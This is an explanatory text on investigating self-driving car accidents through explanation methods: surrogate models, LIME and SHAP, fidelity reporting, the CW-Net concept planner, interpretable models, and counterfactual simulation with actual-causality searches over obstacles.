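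Machine learning can also reduce the computation needed for Sobol indices. Investigators can run a slow simulation perhaps 2,000 times instead of 22,000, train a fast model on the results and calculate the indices from that model. They should test the fast model on simulation runs that were not used to train it, particularly near the braking threshold, where a small error in the score can reverse the decision.

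## Approximating the network with a simpler model

A surrogate model used to explain a network has to be readable, so it is usually a formula with a few weights, a list of rules or a small decision tree. A surrogate built to replace a slow simulation can be as hard to read as the network. Investigators fit the explanatory surrogate to what the network did, not to what it should have done, so a good surrogate of a faulty network reproduces its faults.

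A local surrogate is a simpler model that approximates the network for inputs close to those behind one decision, such as the failure to brake before an impact. A global surrogate approximates the network over the whole range of conditions and can help investigators judge whether the decision was typical of the network.

### Fitting a surrogate step by step

Most surrogates require the same six steps:

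1. Choose the region, meaning which inputs may vary and how far.
2. Sample inputs from that region.
3. Run the network on each sample and record its output.
4. Give more weight to samples close to the accident. A global surrogate skips this step.
5. Fit a readable model to the recorded outputs.
6. Draw fresh samples and measure how closely the model's outputs match the network's. This match is the surrogate's fidelity.

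If the output is a score, a common measure of fidelity is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the network's outputs from their mean)

An R² of 1 means the surrogate always matches the network's output, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the network's average output. If the output is a decision, investigators can count how often the surrogate and the network agree.

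In the braking example, suppose the investigator varies all three inputs within 0.05 of their values in the accident. Pedestrian confidence and speed then never add up to more than 1, so the pedestrian-and-speed unit stays at 0, while glare always stays above 0.5. The best linear surrogate is

s = 0.5 − g

The surrogate's R² is exactly 1, even on fresh samples. But the pedestrian does not appear in its formula, and the car does not brake in any of the sampled cases, since the highest score in the region is −0.05. The surrogate therefore describes the network correctly around the accident but cannot show what would have made the car brake.

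Now suppose the investigator keeps speed and glare at their accident values and runs the network with a pedestrian confidence of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The scores are −0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3, and the best straight line through them is

s = 1.8p − 0.54

This line has an R² of about 0.99, slightly worse than the first surrogate's, but it shows that pedestrian confidence matters. However, it puts the braking threshold at p = 0.44 instead of the network's 0.475, so it wrongly predicts braking for any confidence between the two.

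### LIME

The best-known local surrogate is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in 2016. "Model-agnostic" means that it needs only the network's outputs. LIME looks for the readable model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the network, z is a sample, and Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of the surrogate g, which can be measured by the number of inputs it uses. The weight π(z) is commonly exp(−d²/w²), where d is the distance between the sample and the case under investigation, and the width w determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

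For a photograph, LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar colour. Each sample is a copy with some patches greyed out at random, and the surrogate has one weight per patch. The result looks like an occlusion map but takes many combinations of patches into account. Ribeiro and his colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which the wolves stood in snow. They showed a few of its predictions to 27 students with some training in machine learning. Twelve of the students suspected that the classifier relied on snow, and 25 did after seeing LIME's explanations.

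The width can change the answer considerably. The table shows the line fitted to the same five scores with different weights around the accident's pedestrian confidence of 0.2.

| Weighting | Slope | Braking threshold for p |
|---|---|---|
| All samples equal | 1.80 | 0.44 |
| w = 0.4 | 1.56 | 0.45 |
| w = 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.52 |
| The network itself | 0 below p = 0.3, 2 above | 0.475 |

With a small width, the fit depends mostly on the two samples nearest the accident. These lie on either side of the bend at 0.3, so the slope comes out too low and the threshold too high. For an investigator who wants to know when the car would have braked, the samples near the braking threshold matter most, and they can be far from the accident. LIME programs come with a default width, but it is chosen without knowledge of the accident.

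### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, applies an older idea from economics. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a team should share a joint profit if each contributes more or less depending on who else has already joined. His answer was to average each member's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble. SHAP treats the inputs as the team and the network's output as the profit:

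φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i. The total number of inputs is n, and |S| is the number in S. To calculate f(S), the investigator keeps the inputs in S at their values from the case and replaces the rest with reference values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before input i.

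Take the clearly detected pedestrian from the braking example, where p is 1, v is 0.7, g is 0 and the score is 1.4, and use zero as the reference for every input. The Shapley value of pedestrian confidence comes from four sets:

| Inputs already present | Share of orders | Effect of adding p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 |
| g | 1/6 | 0 |
| v | 1/6 | 1.4 |
| v and g | 1/3 | 1.4 |

This gives pedestrian confidence a value of 1.4 × (1/6 + 1/3) = 0.7. Speed also receives 0.7 and glare receives 0, so the values add up to the score. Occlusion gave pedestrian confidence and speed 1.4 each, while integrated gradients gave them 0.82 and 0.58. The equal Shapley split makes sense because neither input raises the score without the other, but it comes from a principle for dividing credit, not from a discovery about the network.

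SHAP usually compares the case with an average over many background cases. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each input of the braking network, the average score is about 0.21, and the accident's score is 0.31 lower. SHAP assigns −0.39 to pedestrian confidence, 0.06 to speed and 0.025 to glare. The value for glare is positive because glare lowered the score by 0.1 in the accident, less than the average of 0.125. Someone who read these values without knowing about the background cases might conclude that glare had helped the car to brake.

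The number of sets doubles with each input, so programs estimate the values from a sample. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear surrogate much as LIME does, but the surrogate's inputs are each 1 if the original value is present and 0 if a background value has replaced it. It also weights the samples differently. With ten inputs, a set of one or nine counts 70 times as much as a set of five, because adding an input to an almost empty set, or removing one from an almost full set, shows that input's separate effect most clearly.

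Because these inputs are only on or off, the surrogate cannot predict the score for a pedestrian confidence of 0.4 or 0.5. SHAP divides a difference in output among the input features and does not give a braking threshold.

### Trees and rules for the whole network

A global surrogate has to describe both braking and non-braking cases, which a single straight line rarely can, so decision trees are the usual choice. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists TREPAN (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) among the first methods to extract trees from neural networks. An ordinary tree-building program runs short of examples in the lower branches, because each test divides them again. TREPAN can query the network as often as needed, so it generates new inputs that would reach the branch and runs the network on them. It first extends the tree where it expects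 the largest gain in fidelity.

The small tree in the first section, which brakes if pedestrian confidence is at least 0.5 and speed at least 0.4, is a passable surrogate of the braking network. If all input values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the two agree in 88 per cent of cases, and no other pair of thresholds does noticeably better. By comparison, a surrogate that never brakes agrees in 67 per cent. The tree also misses 23 per cent of the cases in which the network brakes. The two differ because the network compares the sum of two inputs with a limit, which makes its boundary diagonal, while each test in the tree uses only one input. A larger tree could follow the diagonal in small steps, but it would be harder to read.

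Rule extraction can also start from the weights. In a network built from ReLU units, the output is a plain linear formula as long as the same units stay active. The braking network has two such units, so four rules describe it completely:

| Pedestrian-and-speed unit | Glare unit | Score | The car brakes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | Never |
| Inactive | Active | 0.5 − g | Never |
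| Active | Inactive | 2p + 2v − 2 | p + v > 1.125 |
| Active | Active | 2p + 2v − g − 1.5 | 2p + 2v − g > 1.75 |

The second rule applies to the accident, and its formula is the same as the local surrogate with perfect fidelity. The formula's weights of 0, 0 and −1 are the gradient. If the region is small enough, a linear surrogate of a ReLU network therefore gives an investigator no information beyond the gradient.

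A network with 300 ReLU units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ such rules. Many of them can never apply, but the list would still be far too long to read. Researchers have had more success with tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many decision trees. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that one can turn any ensemble into a single tree of minimal size that gives the same answer for every input. A program can quickly check whether two single trees are equivalent, but checking a single tree against an ensemble is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

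The survey also suggests using exact optimisation programs to find the best surrogate of a given size. Investigators could then say, for example, that no other eight-leaf tree imitates the network better on the chosen samples. This would rule out poor fitting as the reason for low fidelity.

### Choosing the region and reporting fidelity

Someone has to choose the size of the region, and that choice can determine the result, as the two lines fitted to the braking example show. Four rules help in choosing the size.

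- The region should contain both outcomes. If the network never brakes in it, no surrogate fitted there can explain what braking would have required. Varying the accident's inputs by up to 0.15 produces braking in only about 1 per cent of cases, so the investigator should go further or add samples from the braking side.
- Only the inputs in question should vary widely. If the dispute is about the detector, pedestrian confidence can run from its recorded value up to 1 while speed and glare stay within their measurement errors.
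- The combinations should be possible on a road. A surrogate fitted to impossible scenes may match the network well there and badly in real traffic.
- Investigators should fix the region before they see the result, then repeat the fit with a smaller and a larger one. If the most important input changes, the report has to say so.

Sampling also needs to be dense enough. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025), which deals with engineering models, notes that a surrogate's error depends on how close together the sampled points are. An investigator can place extra samples around the braking threshold, where errors change the decision. The paper also makes it an axiom that a surrogate always has lower fidelity than the model behind it. The first braking surrogate is an exception of sorts, since it loses no fidelity inside its small region, but real networks rarely have such flat regions.

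A single fidelity figure hides these errors. The table gives several for the line s = 1.8p − 0.54, with speed and glare fixed.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| R² on fresh values of p from 0.2 to 1 | 0.99 |
| Same decision as the network, p from 0.2 to 1 | 95% |
| Same decision for a surrogate that always brakes, p from 0.2 to 1 | 66% |
| Same decision as the network, p within 0.05 of the true threshold | 64% |
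| Score at the accident itself | −0.18, network −0.1 |

A report should include all five, along with the region, the number of samples, the weighting and the random seed. *SMRS* (2025) proposes a common reporting standard for surrogates in science and engineering, including guidelines on the sampling strategy.

Investigators who can still run the network can find its actual threshold by repeated halving, instead of relying on the surrogate's estimate. The network drives on at a pedestrian confidence of 0.2 and brakes at 1.0, so they try 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.5, each time keeping the half in which the decision changes. Ten runs narrow the threshold to a range less than 0.001 wide. This method assumes that the decision changes only once between 0.2 and 1.0, which a few extra runs at other values in that range can help to check.

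A surrogate's fidelity also applies only to the version of the software it was fitted to. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), a paper on surrogates in scientific design, calls trust in a surrogate a "measured, perishable relationship" that retraining or a change in the data voids. For example, if Uber had fitted a surrogate to its September 2018 software, the surrogate's fidelity to that version would have been little evidence that it matched the version driving in Tempe six months earlier.

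When the maker withholds the network, an outside expert can analyse a similar one that gives the same answers, but the two may reach those answers for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) used open language models as stand-ins for closed ones and found that matching predictions did not imply matching attributions. Two driving networks could likewise both miss a pedestrian, one because of glare and the other because of her bicycle. The paper recommends validating a stand-in at the level of the intended analysis. An expert who wants to rely on a stand-in's attributions would therefore have to compare them with the original network's, which requires at least some access to the original.

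### Surrogates of vehicles and control systems

In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) tried the approach on two uncrewed boats on the Charles River in Boston. Software with fixed rules, not a neural network, chose the boats' behaviour, but the researchers treated it as if they could see only its inputs and outputs. They recorded 5,056 moments from ten simulated missions. Each record paired five facts, such as the current objective and whether the boat had found an obstacle, with one of six behaviours, such as surveying or avoiding an obstacle.

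They then compared five kinds of surrogate. A decision tree with at most 15 leaves predicted the right behaviour in 89.8 per cent of cases. A small neural network reached 89.9 per cent but took about six times as long to fit and was much harder to read, so the researchers chose the tree. In a trial with the real boats, the tree was right in 99 per cent of 1,331 cases. The trial was probably an easier test, however, because it did not include holding position, one of the behaviours that the tree had confused with others in simulation.

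One published explanation is false. A boat had already begun its survey, but the tree still predicted the earlier behaviour, so the program explained the wrong one. SHAP attributed the tree's prediction to the current objective alone, although the tree had used three of the five facts. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the boat's software used an internal state they had not recorded. More samples cannot fix this kind of error. An investigator who fits a surrogate to a driving network with a memory could make the same mistake.

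If a surrogate controls a vehicle instead of just labelling its actions, one wrong steering command can take it into situations that the original network never produced and for which the surrogate has no samples. VIPER, a method that Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, runs a decision tree in simulation, records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches, and fits the tree again. It gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would have worse consequences. This weighting also makes sense for accident investigation, where a surrogate must be right about the last few seconds before the crash but may be wrong about hundreds of uneventful seconds earlier in the drive.

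Some newer work builds a surrogate of the camera and leaves the control network as it is. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) trains small models to generate the images a network would receive while braking a car or taxiing an aircraft, so that a program can check the whole control loop. The paper measures fidelity by structural similarity, where 1 means two images are identical. On images not used in training, the best aircraft model scored 0.904. The two braking models scored 0.713 and 0.823, compared with 0.449 and 0.489 for an older type of image generator with many times the parameters. The road scenes were harder to imitate because they are more complex than the runway scenes.

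The paper points out that the check covers only images the surrogate can produce. For an accident, even a similarity of 0.9 might not be enough, because a distant pedestrian takes up so few pixels that an image without her would still be very similar to the original. It would be better to measure whether the network gives the same output for the real and generated images.

### The Concept-Wrapper Network

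However well investigators fit a surrogate after an accident, it was not what drove the car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, describe a way to build readable values into the decision beforehand. Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), developed at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, changes the last part of a planning network:

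1. The planner receives a list of detected objects and produces 146 candidate paths for the car.
2. An encoder turns each path and the surrounding scene into a list of numbers with no readable meaning.
3. In the original planner, a final layer scores each path by how closely it resembles human driving, and the car follows the path with the highest score.
4. CW-Net replaces that layer with a classifier, which turns the encoder's numbers into values for 8 or 10 concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
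5. A new scoring layer receives only these concept values and chooses the path.

The researchers left the rest of the network unchanged. They trained the classifier on scenes with labelled concepts, and trained the new scoring layer to choose the same paths as the original planner. CW-Net is therefore also partly a surrogate, but it drives in place of the original planner. In simulation, its driving results differed from the original's by less than 1 per cent.

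The concepts were much less reliable. Their mean accuracy on scenes kept out of training was 54 per cent. CW-Net detected 77 per cent of the concepts that were present, but only 23 per cent of those it reported were correct. On a combined score from 0 to 1, slow driving reached 0.82 and "close to cyclist" was near zero. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* calls the explanations accurate, but they are at most accurate about the planner's reasons, not about what is on the road.

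Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the scoring layer receives only the concept values. This is an advantage over LIME or SHAP, but a value may contain information that its label doesn't describe. CW-Net drove almost exactly like the original even though its concepts were often wrong, so the value labeled "close to another vehicle" may also have carried information about something else, which researchers call leakage. An investigator could test for leakage by adding or removing a vehicle in the recorded scene and checking whether the value changes accordingly.

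The team tested CW-Net in a Motional car on a private track, where three surprises came up without planning:

- The car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, it set off again.
- The car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" although there was none. After the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with nearly the same readings.
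- The car stopped safely for a cyclist while "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner did not receive cyclists as an input at all and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate emergency system had braked.

For the first of these, the car used a different version of CW-Net, in which the concept classifier runs beside the original scoring layer and does not affect the decision. That explanation was therefore post-hoc, and only the test with the parked vehicles supports it. In the third, the low reading could have come from a poor classifier or from a planner that ignored cyclists, and the researchers needed the later analysis to find out which. In Motional's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) says that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The cyclist test, which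 the same article describes, is a counterexample.

The online studies measured whether the explanations helped people understand the car. After seeing them, 8 of 9 Motional employees and 27 of 30 other participants improved their account of why the car had acted as it did. Another study, with 100 participants, used recordings from Las Vegas made while a person was driving and CW-Net ran in the background. The explanations improved understanding of surprising events but made no significant difference for ordinary ones. None of these studies examined an accident or measured whether CW-Net prevents accidents.

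CW-Net has considerable drawbacks. Training it requires the planner's original data with concept labels, and the team used 500,000 scenes for one version and 3 million for the other. It can explain a decision only in terms of concepts chosen in advance. Drivers also needed time to interpret the percentages, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. The article cites the researchers' project page, which describes CW-Net as a proof of concept for one type of planner.

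The log matters more to accident investigators than the display. Recording ten concept values for each path the car considered would take up little space, and investigators could confirm the values with a replay. The values would immediately show whether the planner had scored the chosen path as close to a pedestrian. If it had not, investigators would still have to find out why, because everything before the classifier is as unreadable as in the original planner.

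### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that trying to explain unreadable models is often misguided. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a surrogate cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because it would then equal the original and make it unnecessary. For example, once an engineer has the exact rules for the braking network, there is no reason to keep the network. A surrogate that agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and a user cannot tell which explanations to trust.

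Rudin's argument depends on readable models being accurate enough. She says that if the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of previous offences, complex models often have little or no advantage. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. A list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. She also argues more generally that many different models usually fit the same data almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple.

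Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an unreadable model if a readable one performs as well. A milder version would require companies that sell an unreadable model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

Readable models are harder to build for camera images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin points to networks that recognise a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, so that a person can see the comparison. In driving, Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020), in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, trained a network to produce a readable map of where other road users are and will be, which their planner uses directly to score each path. They report that it imitated human drivers better than the leading planners of the time and chose much safer paths. This supports Rudin's claim that a readable model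 need not perform worse. But the layers that turn sensor data into the map are still unreadable. If a pedestrian were missing from the map, investigators would be unable to tell why, just as after the Tempe crash they could read the tracking rules but not the reasons the labels changed.

Other critics doubt that simple models are always easy to understand. Zachary Lipton pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a linear model with thousands of heavily processed inputs may be harder to understand than a neural network with simple inputs. In experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), people could predict a transparent model's outputs more easily but were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the visible details distracted them. This is less of a problem for an accident investigator, who has months to study the model, than for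 a safety driver who must react within seconds.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that reliability is more important than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience and trials showed that it worked. His argument may justify allowing a well-tested network on the road, but it doesn't help explain why the network failed in a particular crash.

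Rudin's proposal is for the people who build and approve such systems. An investigator has to explain whichever network was driving, and Rudin's objection to surrogates is weaker if that network still runs. A surrogate that is wrong 10 per cent of the time is dangerous as a final answer, but an investigator can use it to choose which cases to test on the real network. In the braking example, the fitted line might suggest that a pedestrian confidence of 0.45 would have been enough to make the car brake. Running the real network with that confidence gives a score of 0.2, and the car does not brake.

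## Rerunning the accident with parts of the scene changed

Running the braking network once on changed inputs shows whether the car would have begun to brake at that moment, but not whether it would have stopped in time. Braking lowers the car's speed, which is one of the network's inputs, so the network's next decision may also change. To find out how the drive would have ended, investigators have to rerun it in a simulator with part of the scene changed and let the network respond as its inputs change.

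### Why a moving car needs a simulation

Suppose the detector had given the pedestrian a confidence of 0.5 instead of 0.2, with speed at 0.7 and glare at 0.6 as before. The score is then 0.3 and the car brakes. If the confidence stays at 0.5, the score falls to 0.25 once the speed drops to 0.675. That does not exceed the threshold, so the car releases the brakes and rolls on at almost its original speed. But the confidence would probably rise as the car got closer. At a confidence of 1, the car keeps braking until its speed falls to 0.175. Whether it stops in time therefore depends on what the camera records on the way, which depends on how hard the car has already braked.

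A simulator works through this loop many times a second:

1. It calculates what the sensors would record from the car's current position.
2. The network turns these data into a command, such as steering or braking.
3. The simulator moves the car, using a model of its steering, tyres and brakes.
4. It moves the other road users and returns to the first step.

Replaying the recorded decision leaves out the last two steps, because each new image comes from the drive as it actually happened.

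The investigator has to decide when the rerun should start. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) goes back from the failure only by the vehicle's minimum reaction time, because an earlier start could change the whole drive. This works for testing whether a different planner could still have avoided the crash, but the start would be too late for many perception failures. In the Tempe crash, the software began to misclassify the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact, so a rerun of the last second or two would have left out most of the label changes.

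Waymo uses a similar method when a test operator takes over from the software. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company keeps the recorded behaviour up to the takeover and simulates only the next few seconds, to see whether the car would have hit something if the operator had not taken over. Waymo considers this more realistic than an entirely invented scene.

Other road users are harder to simulate, since they might have reacted to the change. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), the other vehicle follows a predetermined path whatever the tested car does. This makes the runs easy to compare, but if the tested car brakes earlier, a vehicle behind it may run into it even though a real driver would have slowed down. *CounterScene* (2026) uses a learned model to simulate how the rest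 of the scene develops after one vehicle's behaviour changes. It starts with safe recordings and makes them dangerous, for example by having a merging car stop giving way, whereas an investigator would start with a crash and try to make it a safe drive. Because the learned model may get the reactions wrong, it makes sense to run the scene with both fixed paths and simulated reactions, and report whether the result is the same.

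### The smallest change that makes the car brake

A counterfactual is a changed version of the case with a different outcome. The table shows how a single input would have to change for the car in the braking example to brake.

| Input | Value in the accident | Value at which the car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian confidence p | 0.2 | Above 0.475 |
| Speed v | 0.7 | Above 0.975 |
| Glare g | 0.6 | None |

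Removing the glare raises the score only to 0, so no value of g is enough to change the decision. Pedestrian confidence or speed, changed alone, has to rise by just over 0.275, so the two counterfactuals are equally close to the accident.

However, nobody would accept the counterfactual about speed as the cause, because it would mean that the car hit a pedestrian by going too slowly. The counterfactual is valid, since the network would have braked at a speed of 0.98, and it shows that the network needs more evidence of a pedestrian at low speed than at high speed. But people expect a detector to recognise pedestrians and do not expect a car to speed up towards them. Investigators rely on such expectations to choose between valid counterfactuals, and the network's formula does not contain them. On a real road, a faster car would also have arrived earlier, and might have passed before the pedestrian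 stepped out or hit her harder.

Changing several inputs at once can bring the counterfactual closer to the accident. The closest one, measured in a straight line, raises confidence and speed by about 0.12 each and lowers glare by about 0.06. Its distance from the accident is 0.18 instead of 0.275, but it changes all three inputs and is harder to turn into a recommendation.

In *A Framework for Explaining Accident Scenarios for Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Wahbi, Mansy and colleagues recorded simulated crashes along with conditions such as the obstacle detector's range and whether the brakes worked. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict crashes. Then they looked for counterfactuals, which are changes to the conditions that reverse the model's prediction. They judged each counterfactual by how far it was from the original scenario, how many conditions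 it changed and whether the new values were plausible together.

For one crash into a stationary object, the search returned a counterfactual in which the brakes were repaired and the detector's range was shortened from 60 metres to 33. The repair makes sense, but it is hard to see how a shorter range would help. It may change only the forest's prediction, and checking that would require rerunning the simulated car. Some ordinary crash-free recordings were also closer to the crash than this counterfactual was, so the researchers concluded that the search had not found the closest one.

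Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*, also train a model on earlier runs, but use it only to suggest changes. Their program, DeCaF, then tries each suggestion in the simulator. They tested it on 402 failing runs of an automatic gearbox, a cruise control system and a line of five cars. In one gearbox run, the engine exceeded its limit of 4,750 revolutions per minute, and DeCaF found a combination of throttle and brake changes at three moments that kept it below the limit.

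The best version of DeCaF found a working change for 82 per cent of the failures on average, and 9 per cent of its suggestions did not work in the simulator. More than half of the worst version's suggestions did not work. An investigator who trusted the learned model without rerunning the system would have reported these ineffective changes as ways to prevent the failure. Ghazal and colleagues also restored the original values of one input at a time to check whether each part of a change was needed. That check would have shown whether the shorter detector range in the earlier example made any difference.

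A search for small changes can also produce useless answers, such as that the car would not have crashed if it had never moved. Feng and colleagues, whose ROCAS method reruns simulated crashes, exclude this answer by requiring the drive to stay nearly the same until shortly before the accident. Their search also favours changing few things, and changing things close to the car and in front of it. It can alter the traffic lights, the fog, the angle of the sun, and a vehicle's model, colour, position and speed.

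### Two causes that are each enough

The but-for test, a common way to identify a cause, counts A as a cause of B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. The test fails if two causes are each enough on their own. Suppose in another accident the pedestrian detector reported 0.2 instead of 0.9, and the speed sensor also failed and reported 0.1 instead of 0.9. Glare was again 0.6.

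| Faults corrected | p | v | Score | Brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | No |
| Detector | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | No |
| Speed sensor | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | No |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 | Yes |

The car still fails to brake if only one fault is corrected, so neither fault counts as a cause under the but-for test, even though the car failed to brake because of them. Elimelech and colleagues illustrate this problem with an example from philosophy in which two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest, and either match alone would have burned it down.

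Actual causality, a framework developed by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, solves this by considering changes to several conditions at once. In the version used here, a set of conditions is a cause if changing the whole set would have changed the outcome but changing only part of it would not have. The two sensor faults together meet this definition, and each is part of the cause. The framework explains a single past event, whereas the more familiar statistical study of causes predicts the effects a cause usually has.

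Researchers at King's College London and Rice University have applied actual causality to crashes of a simulated car. A neural network steers the car along a track with round obstacles, using an image from a lidar scanner. Each obstacle has a switch, called a mask, which keeps the obstacle where it stood in the crash when set to 1 and removes it when set to 0. The researchers set the masks, run the simulation and see whether the car crashes as before. This resembles covering patches of an image, except that the simulation also shows what happens to the car afterwards.

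The track's shape and width cannot be switched off, because the car cannot drive without a track. Any explanation therefore applies only to that track, and the method cannot show whether a wider one would have prevented the crash.

### Sufficient and necessary explanations

With these switches, investigators can start from an empty track and put obstacles back, or start from the original scene and take obstacles away.

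A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are removed. "Smallest" means that no part of the set would reproduce the crash alone. A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome. In the example with two sensor faults, each fault is a sufficient explanation by itself, but the necessary explanation includes both because the failure still occurs if only one is repaired.

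Yaacov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a crash into obstacle 6. The table lists what happened when they changed the scene.

| Change to the scene | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only 3, 5 and 6 | Same crash |
| Keep only 1, 5 and 6 | Same crash |
| Remove 3 | Same crash |
| Remove 1 and 3 | Different outcome |
| Keep only 1 and 3 | Original crash does not occur |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation, and so are 1, 5 and 6. An investigator who found only the first set might recommend moving obstacle 3, but the car would still crash in the same way because obstacle 1 can take its place. Obstacles 1 and 3 together are a necessary explanation. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent a crash into it, but wouldn't explain why the car steered towards it.

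The degree of responsibility measures how much an obstacle mattered. It is

1 / (size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains the obstacle)

or 0 if there is no such explanation. Obstacles 1 and 3 have a responsibility of 1/2 each, because removing either one alone is not enough. Obstacle 6 has a responsibility of 1. With ten interchangeable obstacles, all of which would have to go, each would have a responsibility of 1/10. The word has no legal or moral meaning here, and a plastic cone can have a responsibility of 1.

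### Which obstacles and crashes count

The group adds two rules that image classifiers do not need. The first is that only obstacles the car's sensors observed before the crash can be part of an explanation. If the car crashes early, for example, obstacles at the end of the track cannot have caused the crash. The second is that unobserved obstacles must still be taken into account, because a car that gets past the original crash site in a rerun may meet them. Elimelech and colleagues point out that an unobserved obstacle can therefore prevent a set of obstacles from being an explanation.

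The rerun also has to produce the same type of crash, which the researchers define as the car hitting the same obstacle. In one of their examples, the car still crashed after they had removed an obstacle, but at a different place, so the remaining obstacles did not explain the original crash. If any crash counted, the search could return an explanation of a different accident. Requiring an identical path would be too strict, because moving the car by a millimetre would make it a different event and the search would find nothing useful.

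For a real accident, somebody has to decide which crashes count as the same type. If the types depend only on the object hit, hitting the same pedestrian at 39 mph and at 10 mph would count as the same type, although she would be far more likely to survive the slower crash. An investigator could define the types by impact speed as well.

For a set of obstacles to count as a necessary explanation, removing them only has to prevent the original type of crash, so the set still counts if the car hits something else instead. Anyone who wants to recommend a change should check that the car completes its journey with that change.

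### How the search works

With n observed obstacles, there are 2ⁿ ways to set the switches, so trying all of them takes 64 runs for six obstacles and 32,768 for fifteen. Elimelech and colleagues developed a faster search that uses estimates of responsibility:

1. Remove random groups of observed obstacles from the original scene, for example 200 different groups, and run the simulation for each.
2. Keep the groups whose removal changed the type of outcome, and discard any group that contains a smaller one from the list.
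3. Estimate each obstacle's responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining group that contains it.
4. Rank the obstacles by responsibility.
5. Starting from an empty track, put back the highest-ranked obstacle, then the next, until the original crash happens again.
6. Try every subset of these obstacles to find the smallest one that still reproduces the crash.

To find a necessary explanation, Yaacov and colleagues change the last two steps. They remove the highest-ranked obstacles from the original scene until the outcome changes, then check whether removing fewer would have been enough.

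A poor estimate of responsibility makes the search slower but does not make the answer wrong. In the worst case, the program puts back every obstacle, which reproduces the original crash, and the last step then removes the unnecessary ones. That last step can take a lot of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with each obstacle the program put back.

### The experiment with 32 crashes

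The group presented its first results at ICRA 2026, a robotics conference. Elimelech and colleagues used LiteRacer, a simple driving simulator, and its standard neural network. They searched for obstacle arrangements that made the car crash, rather than using real accidents, and collected eight crashes for each obstacle count (6, 9, 12 and 15). The table gives the median number of simulation runs. The figures for the guided search include the random samples from its first step.

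| Obstacles | Exhaustive search | Guided, 100 samples | Guided, 200 samples | Guided, 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

At 15 obstacles, the guided search with 200 samples needed 399 runs, about a third of the exhaustive search's 1,152. Both found explanations with a median size of three obstacles. At six obstacles, the guided search wasn't worth using, because the samples alone took more runs than trying everything. With only 100 samples, it was also slower at 15 obstacles, because the poor ranking left too many obstacles to sort out at the end.

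Leaving out the last step reduced the number of runs at 15 obstacles to 207 but raised the median size of the explanation from 3 obstacles to 7.5. An investigator would rarely want to save time this way, because if each run took 30 seconds, 399 runs would take a little over three hours and 1,152 runs less than ten hours.

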